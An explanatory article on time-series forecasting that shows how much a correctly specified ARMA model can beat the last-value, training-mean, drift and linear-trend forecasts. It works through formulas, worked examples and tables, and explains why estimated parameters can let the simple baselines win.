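# Testing whether a fitted ARMA model forecasts better than the last value, the training mean and a straight line

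## What is an ARMA forecast, and which simple forecasts is it compared with?

An autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model is a statistical formula that predicts a series of measurements from its past values and the errors of past predictions. The underlying methods go back to electrical engineers of the 1930s and 1940s, and the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a systematic way of applying them to business and economic data in the 1970s (Nau, 2014, *Introduction to ARIMA models*). An ARMA model produces a forecast whether or not the series is predictable, so forecasters compare its forecasts with alternatives that need almost no modelling: the last observed value, the average of the past data, or a straight line fitted to them.

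Suppose an analyst has 100 months of data, fits an ARMA model, and reports a root mean squared error (roughly the size of a typical miss) of 0.8. A reader cannot judge whether that is good without knowing how much the series usually changes from month to month. Repeating last month's value would have done better if the series seldom moves by more than 0.5, but an error of 0.8 may be impressive if the series often jumps by 3. The reader also needs to know whether the analyst measured the error on months used to fit the model.

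### The parts of the model

A time series is a sequence of observations in order of time, y(1), y(2), ..., y(T), usually at equal intervals. Its past values help to predict later ones only if values near each other in time are related. The autocorrelation at lag h, written ρ(h), is the correlation between values h steps apart. If ρ(1) is strongly positive in a monthly series, an above-average month tends to precede another above-average month. In a series of independent values, every true autocorrelation is zero, though estimates from a finite sample scatter around zero. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives the usual rule of thumb that an estimate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds 2/√T. For 100 months the threshold is 0.2, so an estimated ρ(1) of 0.15 would not differ significantly from zero.

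ARMA models apply to stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. A textbook chapter, *Time Series Modeling*, explains that this stability allows a forecaster to use past behaviour to predict the future. A series that grows steadily is not stationary, because its mean keeps rising. A random walk is not stationary either, because it moves by an unpredictable step each period and has no fixed level to return to.

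The raw material of the model is a sequence of random shocks, ε(t). Each shock has mean zero and the same variance as the others, and is independent of everything that came before; statisticians call such a sequence white noise. The simplest model with both an autoregressive and a moving-average part is the ARMA(1,1):

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t) + θ·ε(t−1)

The autoregressive (AR) coefficient φ sets how much of the previous value carries over, and the moving-average (MA) coefficient θ sets how much of the previous shock does. An ARMA(p,q) model uses the last p values and the last q shocks instead of just one of each. Many textbooks put a minus sign before θ, so a published θ of 0.4 may correspond to −0.4 in the equation above.

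The ARMA(1,1) is stationary only if φ lies between −1 and 1, and the mean of the series is then μ = c/(1−φ). Nau likens the autoregressive part to a restoring force that pulls the series back towards this mean. The series returns quickly when φ is near zero and slowly when φ is near one.

### From the equation to a forecast

The best forecast depends on how errors are penalized. According to Florida State University's lecture slides *Forecasting*, it is the mean of the possible outcomes, given everything known so far, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if the penalty is the absolute error. The two are the same when the shocks are normally distributed, and ARMA forecasts ordinarily use the mean.

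To compute it, the forecaster writes the equation for the next period and replaces each term with its expected value. Observed values stay as they are. Past shocks stay too, because the forecaster can recover them from the data as past one-step errors. Future shocks become zero: they average zero, and nothing in the past helps to predict them. The date from which the forecast looks ahead is the forecast origin, here T, and the number of steps ahead is the horizon, h. For the ARMA(1,1),

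ŷ(T+1) = c + φ·y(T) + θ·ε(T)

ŷ(T+2) = c + φ·ŷ(T+1)

and every later forecast repeats the second line, with the previous forecast standing in for the value that nobody has yet observed.

As an example, suppose the series is 10, 13, 12, 16, 14, with c = 6.5, φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, so that the mean is 13. These parameters are assumed, to show the arithmetic, because five values are too few to estimate three parameters. There is no earlier value from which to forecast period 1, so its shock is set to zero. The forecast for period 2 is 6.5 + 0.5·10 = 11.5. The actual value is 13, so the shock is 1.5. The forecast for period 3 is 6.5 + 0.5·13 + 0.4·1.5 = 13.6, the actual value is 12, and the shock is −1.6. The same steps give shocks of 4.14 in period 4 and −2.16 in period 5. The first forecast beyond the data, for period 6, is therefore 6.5 + 0.5·14 − 0.4·2.16 = 12.64. Using that forecast in place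 of an actual value, with a shock of zero, gives 12.82 for period 7, and repeating the step gives 12.91 for period 8. The last value is above the mean, but the first forecast is below it because the value in period 5 fell short of its forecast of about 16.2, and part of that shortfall carries over.

Without the moving-average part, the repeated substitution reduces to ŷ(T+h) = μ + φ^h·(y(T) − μ). The forecast is the mean plus a share of the last value's deviation from it, and that share shrinks with each step. Cryer and Chan's textbook chapter *Forecasting* applies this formula to a colour measurement from an industrial process, with an estimated mean of 74.33, φ of 0.57 and a last value of 67. The forecast is 70.1 one step ahead, 71.9 two steps ahead, 73.9 five steps ahead and 74.3, almost at the mean, ten steps ahead. In a pure moving-average model with one past shock, every forecast from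 the second step onward equals the mean exactly.

Forecasts from any stationary ARMA model end up at the mean in this way. Cryer and Chan observe that a forecast can improve on the mean only because observations depend on one another, and that this dependence fades as the horizon grows. Their formulas treat the parameters as known, as do those in Box and Jenkins's chapter *Forecasting*. Box and Jenkins add that errors in the estimates do little harm unless the model was fitted to few data points.

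### Training data, test data and the RMSE

To measure how well a model forecasts, the analyst splits the series by date. The analyst chooses and fits the model on the earlier part, the training set, and uses the later part, the test set, only to score it. With 100 months of data, the training set might be months 1 to 80 and the test set months 81 to 100. A one-step forecast of month 81 then has month 80 as its origin.

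The score is usually the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between actual values and forecasts, or its square root, the RMSE, which is in the same units as the series. Errors of 1, −1 and 0 give an MSE of 0.67 and an RMSE of 0.82. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 4 adds as much to the MSE as sixteen errors of 1.

Errors on the training set tend to be smaller than errors on new data, because fitting chooses the parameters to make the training errors small and may fit some of the noise. Duke University's *Three types of forecasts* shows the effect on a series of 100 observations with the last 20 held back. The model had only one parameter besides the noise variance, so it had little room to overfit. The MSE was 0.89 on the training data and 1.02 on the test data, or 0.94 and 1.01 as RMSE. A rise this small is a good result, and the error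 can rise much more when a model has many parameters and a short history.

### Four forecasts that cost almost nothing

A baseline is a simple forecast that the fitted model has to beat. Four are standard for series without a seasonal pattern, and each needs only the training data. *Introduction to Forecasting*, a chapter of a university textbook, implements all four in a few lines of code. Seasonal series have their own versions, such as the value from the same month last year.

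- The training-mean forecast is the average of the training data, at every horizon: ŷ(T+h) = ȳ. Meteorologists call it climatology.
- The last-value forecast repeats the latest observation: ŷ(T+h) = y(T). It also goes by the names naive, no-change, persistence and driftless random-walk forecast.
- The drift forecast adds the average past change for each step ahead: ŷ(T+h) = y(T) + h·(y(T) − y(1))/(T−1).
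- The linear-trend forecast extends a straight line fitted by least squares, the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the data as small as possible: ŷ(T+h) = a + b·(T+h).

For the series 10, 13, 12, 16, 14 the average is 65/5 = 13 and the last value is 14. The four changes are 3, −1, 4 and −2, which average 1. The least-squares line has slope 1.1 and intercept 9.7.

| Forecast | Period 6 | Period 7 | Period 8 |
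|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Last value | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Drift | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Linear trend | 16.3 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| ARMA(1,1) with the assumed parameters | 12.64 | 12.82 | 12.91 |

The drift and linear-trend forecasts are both sloping lines with nearly equal slopes here, but they start from different points. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, explains that a least-squares line always passes through the centre of the data, in this case the value 13 at period 3, whereas the drift forecast starts from the latest observation. At period 5, the fitted line is at 15.2 and the actual value is 14. The trend forecast for period 6 returns to the fitted line, which assumes that the shortfall of 1.2 is temporary, while the drift forecast assumes that it is permanent.

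In a long series, these forecasts differ widely in how much they respond to the last value. If the last of 100 training values had been one unit higher, the one-step linear-trend forecast would rise by only 0.04 and the training mean by 0.01, while the last-value forecast would rise by 1 and the drift forecast by 1.01. A weakness of the drift forecast is that its slope depends only on the first and last observations, so it can change a good deal with the choice of starting date.

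### The baselines as small ARIMA models

Each of these forecasts is the best forecast under some simple model. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) gives such models for two of them. If the series is a constant plus noise, y(t) = c + ε(t), the best forecast is c, and its least-squares estimate is the training mean. This is an ARMA(0,0) model with a constant. If the series is a random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t), setting the future shocks to zero gives the last value as the forecast at every horizon.

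The random walk is not stationary, so including it in the same family requires differencing. Box and Jenkins, in the chapter *Linear Nonstationary Models*, observe that many series, such as stock prices, behave as though they had no fixed mean, although their differences may be stationary. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is an ARMA(p,q) model of a series that has been differenced d times; the I stands for "integrated". With d = 1, the model describes changes from one period to the next. The last-value forecast therefore comes from ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant, as the table of special cases in *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* shows. Adding a constant gives the drift forecast.

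Today's level is known, so adding a forecast of tomorrow's change to it gives a forecast of tomorrow's level with the same error. If the predicted change is 1 and the actual change is 3, both forecasts are 2 too low. For longer horizons, the forecaster adds up the predicted changes. Predicting a change of zero therefore repeats the last value. Predicting the average past change gives the drift forecast, which is the training-mean forecast applied to changes.

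The linear trend is a less natural member of the ARIMA family. Its model is a line plus noise, y(t) = a + b·t + ε(t), and taking differences gives b + ε(t) − ε(t−1). Formally, this is an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant and θ = −1. At this boundary value, the past shocks cannot be recovered from the data in the usual way, so analysts fit the line directly.

The other three forecasts are special cases of the ARMA(1,1) equation with φ and θ fixed in advance. Setting both to zero gives the training mean. Setting φ to one and θ to zero gives the drift forecast, or the last-value forecast if c is also zero. The comparison therefore tests whether estimating φ and θ produces better forecasts than fixing them at these values.

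### Why an error needs a baseline

*It's TIME* (2026), a paper on how researchers should test forecasting models, says that measures such as the MSE have no intuitive meaning on their own. It says that comparisons with naive forecasts are also abstract and give little idea of whether a forecast is usable in practice. A model whose RMSE is 10% below that of the last value may indeed still be too inaccurate for someone deciding how much stock to order. But the comparison does show whether the modelling improved on a simple forecast.

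Forecasts often fail to beat simple methods. Steve Morlidge's study of forecasts across several businesses, cited in the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, found that half did not improve on the no-change forecast. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Some simple forecasting methods*, conclude that a new method is not worth considering if it cannot beat the simple ones.

One baseline may not be enough to judge a model by. In *Forecasting with moving averages*, Nau (2014) compares forecasts of a series of 99 observations. The mean has an RMSE of 121 and the last value 122, although they rest on opposite assumptions about how much of the past matters. A simple average of the latest five values has an RMSE of 102. An ARMA model with an RMSE of 110 would therefore beat both baselines but still do worse than the five-value average.

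A forecast needs a baseline even when it is scored with a measure such as R², which seems to carry its own scale. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, describes a machine-learning model that forecasts next month's unemployment rate in simulated data. On 58 months held back from the fitting, its R² was 0.87. R² compares a forecast's squared errors with those of a constant set at the average, which is easy to beat when a series drifts slowly away from its average and stays away for long stretches. The last-value forecast had an R² of 0.92 on the same months. Its RMSE was 0.183, compared with 0.224 for the model, a difference that fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

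## How large an advantage can a correct ARMA model have?

The autocorrelations of a series limit how far an ARMA model can beat the last value and the training mean. If the forecaster has the right model and knows its parameters, none of the error comes from estimating them, and the expected MSE of each forecast (its average over all the series that the model could produce) can be derived algebraically. For the simplest autoregressive model with a positive coefficient, the one-step RMSE is at most 13.4% below that of the better of the two baselines, and often only 2 or 3% below.

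Even the correct model makes forecast errors, because nobody can predict future shocks. In *Measuring Predictability*, Diebold and Kilian give the example of white noise with a mean of zero. The best forecast is zero for every period, so the forecasts form a flat line while the actual values fluctuate. They point out that poor accuracy does not necessarily mean that the forecaster failed.

### The errors of the two baselines

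Let V be the variance of a stationary series. If the training set is long enough for its average to match the true mean, the error of the training-mean forecast is the distance between the series and its mean. The average square of that distance is V by definition, so the forecast's MSE is V at every horizon.

The last-value forecast misses by y(T+h) − y(T). The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance here is ρ(h)·V. This gives

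MSE of the last value = V + V − 2ρ(h)·V = 2V(1 − ρ(h))

If values h steps apart are uncorrelated, the last-value forecast has an MSE of 2V, twice that of the mean. Its error includes today's random deviation from the mean, which has no bearing on the future value, as well as the future value's own unpredictable deviation.

Lunsford and West (2023) point out in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias* that these errors nevertheless average close to zero. The one-step errors are y(2) − y(1), y(3) − y(2) and so on, so they sum to the last value minus the first. Over 100 forecasts, the average error is that difference divided by 100. The squared errors may still be large, so an average error near zero doesn't show that the last value forecasts the series well.

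Medel and Pincheira (2016), in *Forecasting with a Random Walk*, prove that the MSE of the last value stays bounded at every horizon if the series is stationary. In any stationary ARMA model, the autocorrelations fade to zero and this MSE settles at 2V. Weather forecasts show the same pattern. According to *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), the last value starts out more accurate than climatology, but its RMSE levels off at √2, or about 1.41, times that of climatology.

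The last value beats the mean when 2V(1 − ρ(h)) is less than V, which happens exactly when ρ(h) exceeds 0.5. For a series with a variance of 4, ρ(1) = 0.6 and ρ(2) = 0.36, the mean has an RMSE of 2 at both horizons. The last value does better one step ahead, with an RMSE of 1.79, but worse two steps ahead, with an RMSE of 2.26. The rule requires only stationarity and the autocorrelation at the relevant horizon, so it holds whether or not an ARMA model describes the series. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) treats the autocorrelation at lag h as the main guide to choosing between the two.

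The linear-trend and drift forecasts add nothing new under these assumptions. A stationary series has no trend, so a line fitted to enough data is flat and lies at the mean. The average change in the series is zero in the long run, so the drift forecast becomes the last value.

### The AR(1) forecast as a weighted average

Now suppose that the series follows an AR(1), the ARMA(1,1) with θ = 0. Substituting the equation into itself h times gives

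y(T+h) − μ = φ^h·(y(T) − μ) + ε(T+h) + φ·ε(T+h−1) + ... + φ^(h−1)·ε(T+1)

The first term on the right is the forecast, measured from the mean. The other terms are future shocks, and their sum is the forecast error. If each shock has variance σ², the error has variance σ²(1 + φ² + ... + φ^(2h−2)). For two steps this is σ²(1 + φ²), as in a worked example in *Time Series Modeling*.

To express the result in terms of V, note that the variance of the series must be the same in every period. Since y(t) − μ is φ times the previous deviation plus a new shock, V = φ²V + σ², and so V = σ²/(1 − φ²). Adding up the geometric series then gives

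MSE of the true AR(1) = V(1 − φ^(2h))

The forecast itself has a simple relation to the two baselines. Rearranging it gives

ŷ(T+h) = φ^h·y(T) + (1 − φ^h)·μ

which for positive φ is a weighted average of the last value and the mean, with weight φ^h on the last value. In Cryer and Chan's colour series, the last value has a weight of 57% one step ahead and only 6% five steps ahead.

The same average is useful even when the series is not an AR(1). With weight w on the last value and 1 − w on the mean, the expected MSE is V(1 − 2w·ρ(h) + w²). This gives the two results above, V when w is zero and 2V(1 − ρ(h)) when w is one. The expression is smallest at w = ρ(h), where it equals V(1 − ρ(h)²). Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive this forecast and treat the two baselines as its extreme cases, with the last value for a series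 that hardly varies and the mean for white noise. In an AR(1), ρ(h) equals φ^h, so the best average is the true model's forecast. Earlier values cannot improve it, because they add no information about the future once the latest value is known.

Meteorologists knew most of this long ago. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared the MSEs of the mean, the last value and their best combination. The paper set out when the mean beats the last value, when the reverse holds, and why the combination is superior to either. Murphy noted that these results had been in the meteorological literature for more than 30 years but had little effect on how forecasters checked their work. Part of the reason may be that the combination is harder to beat, so using it as the standard would, as Murphy warned, lower the skill scores of many operational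 weather forecasts.

Some forecasters now routinely use it under the name damped persistence. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, uses damped persistence as a baseline alongside climatology. The study removes the seasonal cycle and then, at each point on the map, regresses the later deviation from normal on the current one. The fitted slope serves as ρ(h).

### The 13.4% ceiling

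The relative RMSE is the square root of the model's one-step MSE divided by the baseline's. It is √(1 − φ²) against the mean and √((1 + φ)/2) against the last value. The second expression is simpler because 1 − φ² equals (1 − φ)(1 + φ) and the factor 1 − φ cancels.

| φ | Relative RMSE against last value | Relative RMSE against mean | Reduction against the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
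| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.922 | 0.714 | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.436 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.141 | 0.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 13.4% |
| −0.9 | 0.224 | 0.436 | 56.4% |

With φ = 0.9, the model has less than half the RMSE of the mean, but repeating the last value does almost as well as the model. With φ = 0.2, the mean comes within 2% of the model, which beats the last value by 22.5%.

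For positive φ, the model's advantage over the better baseline peaks at φ = 0.5. Below that value the mean is the better baseline, and the model's advantage grows as φ rises. Above it the last value is better, and the advantage shrinks because the model's forecast moves closer to the last value. At φ = 0.5 both baselines have an MSE of V, and the model's forecast is their simple average. Their errors have a correlation of only 0.5, so they partly cancel and the average has an MSE of 0.75V. The model's RMSE is therefore 0.866 times that of either baseline, a reduction of 13.4%.

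A large advantage over only the last value can be a bad sign. For positive φ, the AR(1)'s advantage over the last value approaches its upper limit of 29.3% as φ approaches zero. Near zero, the series is almost white noise and the model does little more than predict the mean.

The ceiling also helps in judging a fitted model. If the true φ is 0.5, a fitted AR(1) that cuts the RMSE of the better baseline by 10% has achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement. If the true φ is 0.9, the same 10% is four times what the true model would achieve on average, so luck in the test period or a calculation error is a more likely explanation than modelling skill. *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues for this kind of scoring, in which a forecast's improvement on the reference is divided by the improvement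 that a perfect forecasting model would make. The paper's reference is the best combination of the mean and the last value. A true AR(1) forecast is that same combination, so it cannot beat the reference.

The ceiling does not hold when φ is negative, because a value above the mean then tends to be followed by one below it. An AR(1) model forecasts this reversal. Using the last value puts the forecast on the wrong side of the mean, and using the mean makes no allowance for the reversal. With a mean of 50, a last value of 60 and φ = −0.9, the model's forecast is 41, which is outside the range between the two baselines because the weight on the last value is negative. As φ approaches −1, the model's RMSE falls towards zero relative to both baselines. Two steps ahead, the series tends to be back on its original side of the mean. The weight is then 0.81, and the model's advantage over the last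 value shrinks to 4.9%.

### How the advantage changes with the horizon

For longer horizons, φ^h replaces φ in the two ratios. If φ = 0.9, the ratios at horizon 2 are the same as for a one-step forecast with φ = 0.81, and at horizon 10 the same as for one with φ = 0.35. A single series therefore passes through the whole range of cases as the horizon grows. The MSEs below are multiples of V.

| Horizon h | ρ(h) | MSE of last value | MSE of mean | MSE of true AR(1) | RMSE reduction against the better baseline |
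|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.190 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.380 | 1 | 0.344 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 1 | 0.570 | 9.0% |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.937 | 1 | 0.718 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.478 | 1.043 | 1 | 0.771 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 1.303 | 1 | 0.878 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.122 | 1.757 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.7% |

The last value is the better baseline up to h = 6, and the mean is better from h = 7. The switch comes when φ^h falls to one half, at h = log(0.5)/log(φ), which is about 6.6 here. This horizon is the half-life of a deviation, the time the series is expected to take to return halfway to its mean. The half-life is one step when φ = 0.5 and 69 steps when φ = 0.99.

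An analyst who compared this model only with the last value would see its advantage grow steadily, from 2.5% at one step to 25% at twenty. The advantage over the mean alone would shrink from 56% to 0.7% over the same range, as the model's MSE rises to 0.985V at h = 20. The advantage over whichever baseline is better at each horizon is small at both ends of the range and largest near the horizon where the mean becomes the better baseline.

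A similar switch appears in solar forecasting. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) compares forecasts made by averaging the latest n values. With n = 1 the forecast is the last value, and with a very large n it approaches climatology. Small n did better at short horizons. Beyond a certain horizon, climatology beat the average for any moderate n, and the researchers see little sense in using such averages as a benchmark there.

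Real series need not lose predictability at the steady rate of an AR(1). Diebold and Kilian measure predictability as one minus the ratio of a short-horizon forecast's MSE to a long-horizon forecast's MSE. For an AR(1), this approaches φ^(2h) at short horizon h as the long horizon increases. They fitted autoregressions with a linear trend to post-war US data and estimated the predictability of private investment at close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% one year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. An AR(1) that started at 80% would still have about 41% after a year, so extrapolating from the one-quarter result would have overstated predictability at one year by a factor of about two.

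Predictability may also return at longer horizons. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) contrasts an AR(1), whose predictability only declines, with a model for monthly data that adds a yearly pattern. The seasonal model's predictability fades after the first few months, then recovers at horizons of about 12, 24 and 36 months. The mean and the last value can both be poor baselines for such a series because neither accounts for the yearly pattern.

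### What a moving-average term can add

An AR(1) forecast combines only the last value and the mean, so it can gain only by weighting them better. Other ARMA models also use older observations, which lets them gain more. An example is the ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.9, θ = −0.5 and a shock variance of one.

The first step is to find the variance of the series. *Time Series Modeling* shows how to write a stationary ARMA model as a sum of past shocks and add up the squared weights. Here the weights are 1, then φ + θ = 0.4, then 0.36, 0.324 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before. Their squares add up to V = 1.842. The formula for the first autocorrelation appears in *ACF PACF Table*, a reference sheet that writes the model with −θ. With the plus sign it is

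ρ(1) = (1 + φθ)(φ + θ)/(1 + 2φθ + θ²) = 0.55·0.4/0.35 = 0.629

The true model's one-step error is the next shock, as for any ARMA model, so its MSE is 1. The mean has an MSE of 1.842, and the last value has 2·1.842·(1 − 0.629) = 1.368. The model's relative RMSE is 0.855 against the last value and 0.737 against the mean. The last value is the better baseline, and the model's RMSE is 14.5% lower, a slightly larger improvement than any AR(1) with a positive coefficient can make over the better of its two baselines.

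Writing the forecast in terms of past observations shows where the extra gain comes from:

ŷ(T+1) = 0.4·y(T) + 0.2·y(T−1) + 0.1·y(T−2) + ... + 0.2·μ

The weights on past values halve at each step back and add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the mean. The best forecast that uses only the last value and the mean gives the last value a weight of 0.629 and has an MSE of 1.114. Its RMSE is 9.8% below that of the last value. Using the older observations as well provides the rest of the improvement, a further 5.3%.

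Older values help here because the latest one is noisy. Such a series can arise when independent measurement noise is added to a slow AR(1) signal with φ = 0.9. In this example, the signal accounts for 70% of the variance and the noise for 30%. The error of the last-value forecast contains noise from both the observation it repeats and the one it predicts. Averaging several recent observations removes part of the noise from the first source.

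The gain is larger when the signal changes more slowly and the noise variance is higher. If signal and noise have equal variance and φ is very close to one, the series has ρ(1) close to 0.5, so both baselines have an MSE of about twice the noise variance. A forecaster who knows the model can average a long run of observations to recover the signal almost exactly, so the forecast error is little more than the noise in the next observation. The relative RMSE approaches √0.5 = 0.707, a reduction of 29.3% against both baselines.

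Voyant and colleagues give a quick check for whether a second past value can help. If ρ(2h) equals ρ(h)², as it does in an AR(1), their two-value forecast reduces to the weighted average of the last value and the mean. In the ARMA(1,1) example, ρ(2) is 0.566, well above the ρ(1)² of 0.395, so a second past value can help.

Models with a longer autoregressive part can also pass the check. Lunsford and West simulated the AR(2) model y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) − 0.1·y(t−2) + ε(t), whose ρ(1) is about 0.45. By the formulas above, the true model's one-step RMSE is 15% below that of the last value and 11% below that of the mean. They made 108 one-step forecasts in each of 1,000 simulated samples, and the last value never had the lower RMSE, even when they estimated the AR(2) from as few as 48 observations. An expected advantage of 15% over the last value is therefore large enough to show up reliably in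 108 forecasts. An AR(1) with φ = 0.9 has an expected advantage of only 2.5%, which errors in the estimated parameters can eliminate.

All these limits apply to forecasts that are linear in the past values. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* shows that, among series with the same autocorrelations, the normally distributed one is the least predictable. If a series contains other kinds of dependence, a nonlinear method may forecast better than the autocorrelations suggest.

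### The random walk

As φ approaches one, the AR(1) forecast approaches the last value and its advantage over the last-value forecast disappears. At φ = 1 and c = 0 the series is a random walk, and the formulas that use V no longer apply because the variance is not finite. The error of the last-value forecast at horizon h is the sum of the next h shocks, so its MSE is hσ². Its RMSE grows with the square root of the horizon, so a four-step forecast has twice the RMSE of a one-step forecast. Nau calls this square-root rule the most important property of the random walk model.

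No forecast based on the past of a random walk can do better than the last value. If a model's forecast differs from the last value by d, its expected squared error is hσ² + d², because the future shocks average zero whatever has happened before. The true ARMA model forecasts the last value, so it only ties with the baseline. If the walk has a known drift, the same argument applies to the drift forecast.

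The training mean, by contrast, is very easy to beat on a random walk. After 100 observations, the mean is so far from the current level that its one-step MSE is about 34σ². Simply repeating the last value would give an RMSE 83% lower. Diebold and Kilian's measure also makes a random walk look highly predictable. With a long horizon of 40 periods, it rates the series 97.5% predictable one step ahead, because the one-step forecast error variance is so much smaller than the variance at 40 periods. The true model's RMSE relative to the last value is still exactly 1, and many exchange rates are close to random walks.

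## Why can a correct model lose once its parameters are estimated?

The advantages calculated so far assume that the forecaster knows φ, θ and the mean. A real forecaster has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates make the forecasts worse. The last-value forecast has no parameters to estimate, so it avoids these errors. If a series returns slowly to its mean, the true model's advantage over the last value is only 2 or 3%, and estimation error can eliminate it even in samples of ordinary length.

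### The cost of each parameter

The simplest case is a constant plus noise. The average of T training values misses the true mean by an error with variance σ²/T. The next shock is independent of that error, so the variances add up and the forecast has an MSE of σ²(1 + 1/T). In a least-squares autoregression, each further coefficient adds roughly the same amount. With k fitted coefficients,

one-step MSE ≈ σ²(1 + k/T)

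On the training data the error moves the other way, to about σ²(1 − k/T).

An AR(1) with a constant has k = 2, so estimating its parameters from 100 training points raises its MSE by 2% and its RMSE by 1%. Box and Jenkins could reasonably say that estimation errors of this size do little harm to a forecast. They matter much more in a comparison with a good baseline, because the model's whole advantage may be about as small.

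The break-even sample size against the last value follows from the formulas of the previous section. The last value has an MSE of 2V(1 − φ), which equals 2σ²/(1 + φ). Setting this equal to σ²(1 + k/T) gives k/T = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), and therefore

T = k(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

| φ | Excess MSE of last value over true model | Break-even T for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 11.1% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 38 |
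| 0.95 | 2.6% | 78 |
| 0.98 | 1.0% | 198 |

In quarterly data, 198 observations span almost 50 years, and with that many the correct model forecasts only as well as the last value. Estimating an unneeded third parameter would raise the break-even point to 297 observations.

The training mean is also estimated, so compared with this baseline the AR(1) adds only the error from estimating φ. When φ is small, knowing it lowers the MSE by about φ²σ², but estimating it raises the MSE by σ²/T. The AR(1) therefore has the lower MSE only if φ² exceeds 1/T, which means |φ| must exceed 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.2 with 25.

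### When φ is close to one

The k/T rule relies on the estimation error in φ being small compared with the distance between φ and one. With φ = 0.9 and 20 observations, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as that distance. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, calculated the exact forecast MSE, including the effect of estimation error, for an AR(1) with a constant and normal shocks. The table compares their results for 20 observations with the MSE of the last-value forecast, with σ² = 1. The standard approximation, 1 + 2/(T−1), gives 1.105 in every row.

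| φ | Exact MSE of fitted AR(1) | MSE of last value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.123 | 1.429 |
| 0.6 | 1.134 | 1.250 |
| 0.8 | 1.155 | 1.111 |
| 0.9 | 1.168 | 1.053 |
| 0.99 | 1.156 | 1.005 |

At φ = 0.8 the break-even rule gives a sample size of only 18, yet a model fitted to 20 observations still loses to the last value. The break-even sizes above are therefore too low for persistent series. The gap is no smaller at longer horizons. For φ = 0.9, the true model's RMSE four steps ahead is 9.0% below that of the last value, but by Magnus and Pesaran's figures, the RMSE of a model fitted to 20 observations is 6.7% above that of the last value.

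Estimates of a high φ also tend to be too low. *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias* (van Giersbergen, 2004) gives the approximate bias: −2φ/T for a model without a constant, −(1 + 3φ)/T with a constant, and −(2 + 4φ)/T with a constant and a linear trend. The first two formulas date from 1954. With φ = 0.9 and 50 observations, the average estimate is about 0.83 in a model with a constant and 0.79 in a model that also has a trend. Part of the reason is that the fitted mean follows the sample. If the series spends most of a short sample above its true mean, the fitted mean is too high, and the series appears to return to its mean more often than it does. With φ estimated at 0.83, the forecasts move halfway back to the mean in about 3.7 steps, when they should take 6.6.

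Correcting the bias does not necessarily bring the estimate closer to the true value. In *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of φ between −0.95 and 0.95. With 15 observations, the estimates were 0.08 too low on average. Their correction removed nearly all of this bias but made the estimates more variable, so the RMSE rose from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 observations, the RMSE rose only from 0.171 to 0.174.

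*Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) shows that in large samples with φ close to 1, sample size and persistence matter mainly through the product T(1 − φ). A φ of 0.9 with 50 observations is thus nearly the same problem as a φ of 0.99 with 500. The paper compares an autoregression that has a constant and a linear trend with a model that fixes φ at one, which gives the drift forecast. Measured on the training data, the squared error added by estimation rises from 3σ²/T when φ is far from one to 7.3σ²/T when φ equals one. Fixing φ at one is better whenever T(1 − φ) is below 8.5, which at φ = 0.95 means fewer than 170 observations. The k/T rule would put the limit at about 4, because the autoregression has two more parameters than the drift forecast.

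The limit also depends on the horizon. Turner (2004), in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection*, derives the combinations of persistence and horizon at which a fitted AR(1) and the last value have equal expected squared errors.

Diebold and Kilian (1999) ran a similar comparison in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulating trending series modelled on US real GNP and forecasting 1 to 100 steps ahead. When φ was 0.99, the fitted AR(1) with a trend beat the drift forecast only in samples of more than about 600 observations, and then only by a small margin. In short samples, the estimated φ was sometimes above one, which made the forecasts diverge as the horizon increased. A few such cases dominated the average squared error at long horizons. Diebold and Kilian conclude that the best forecasting model is not necessarily the true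 one.

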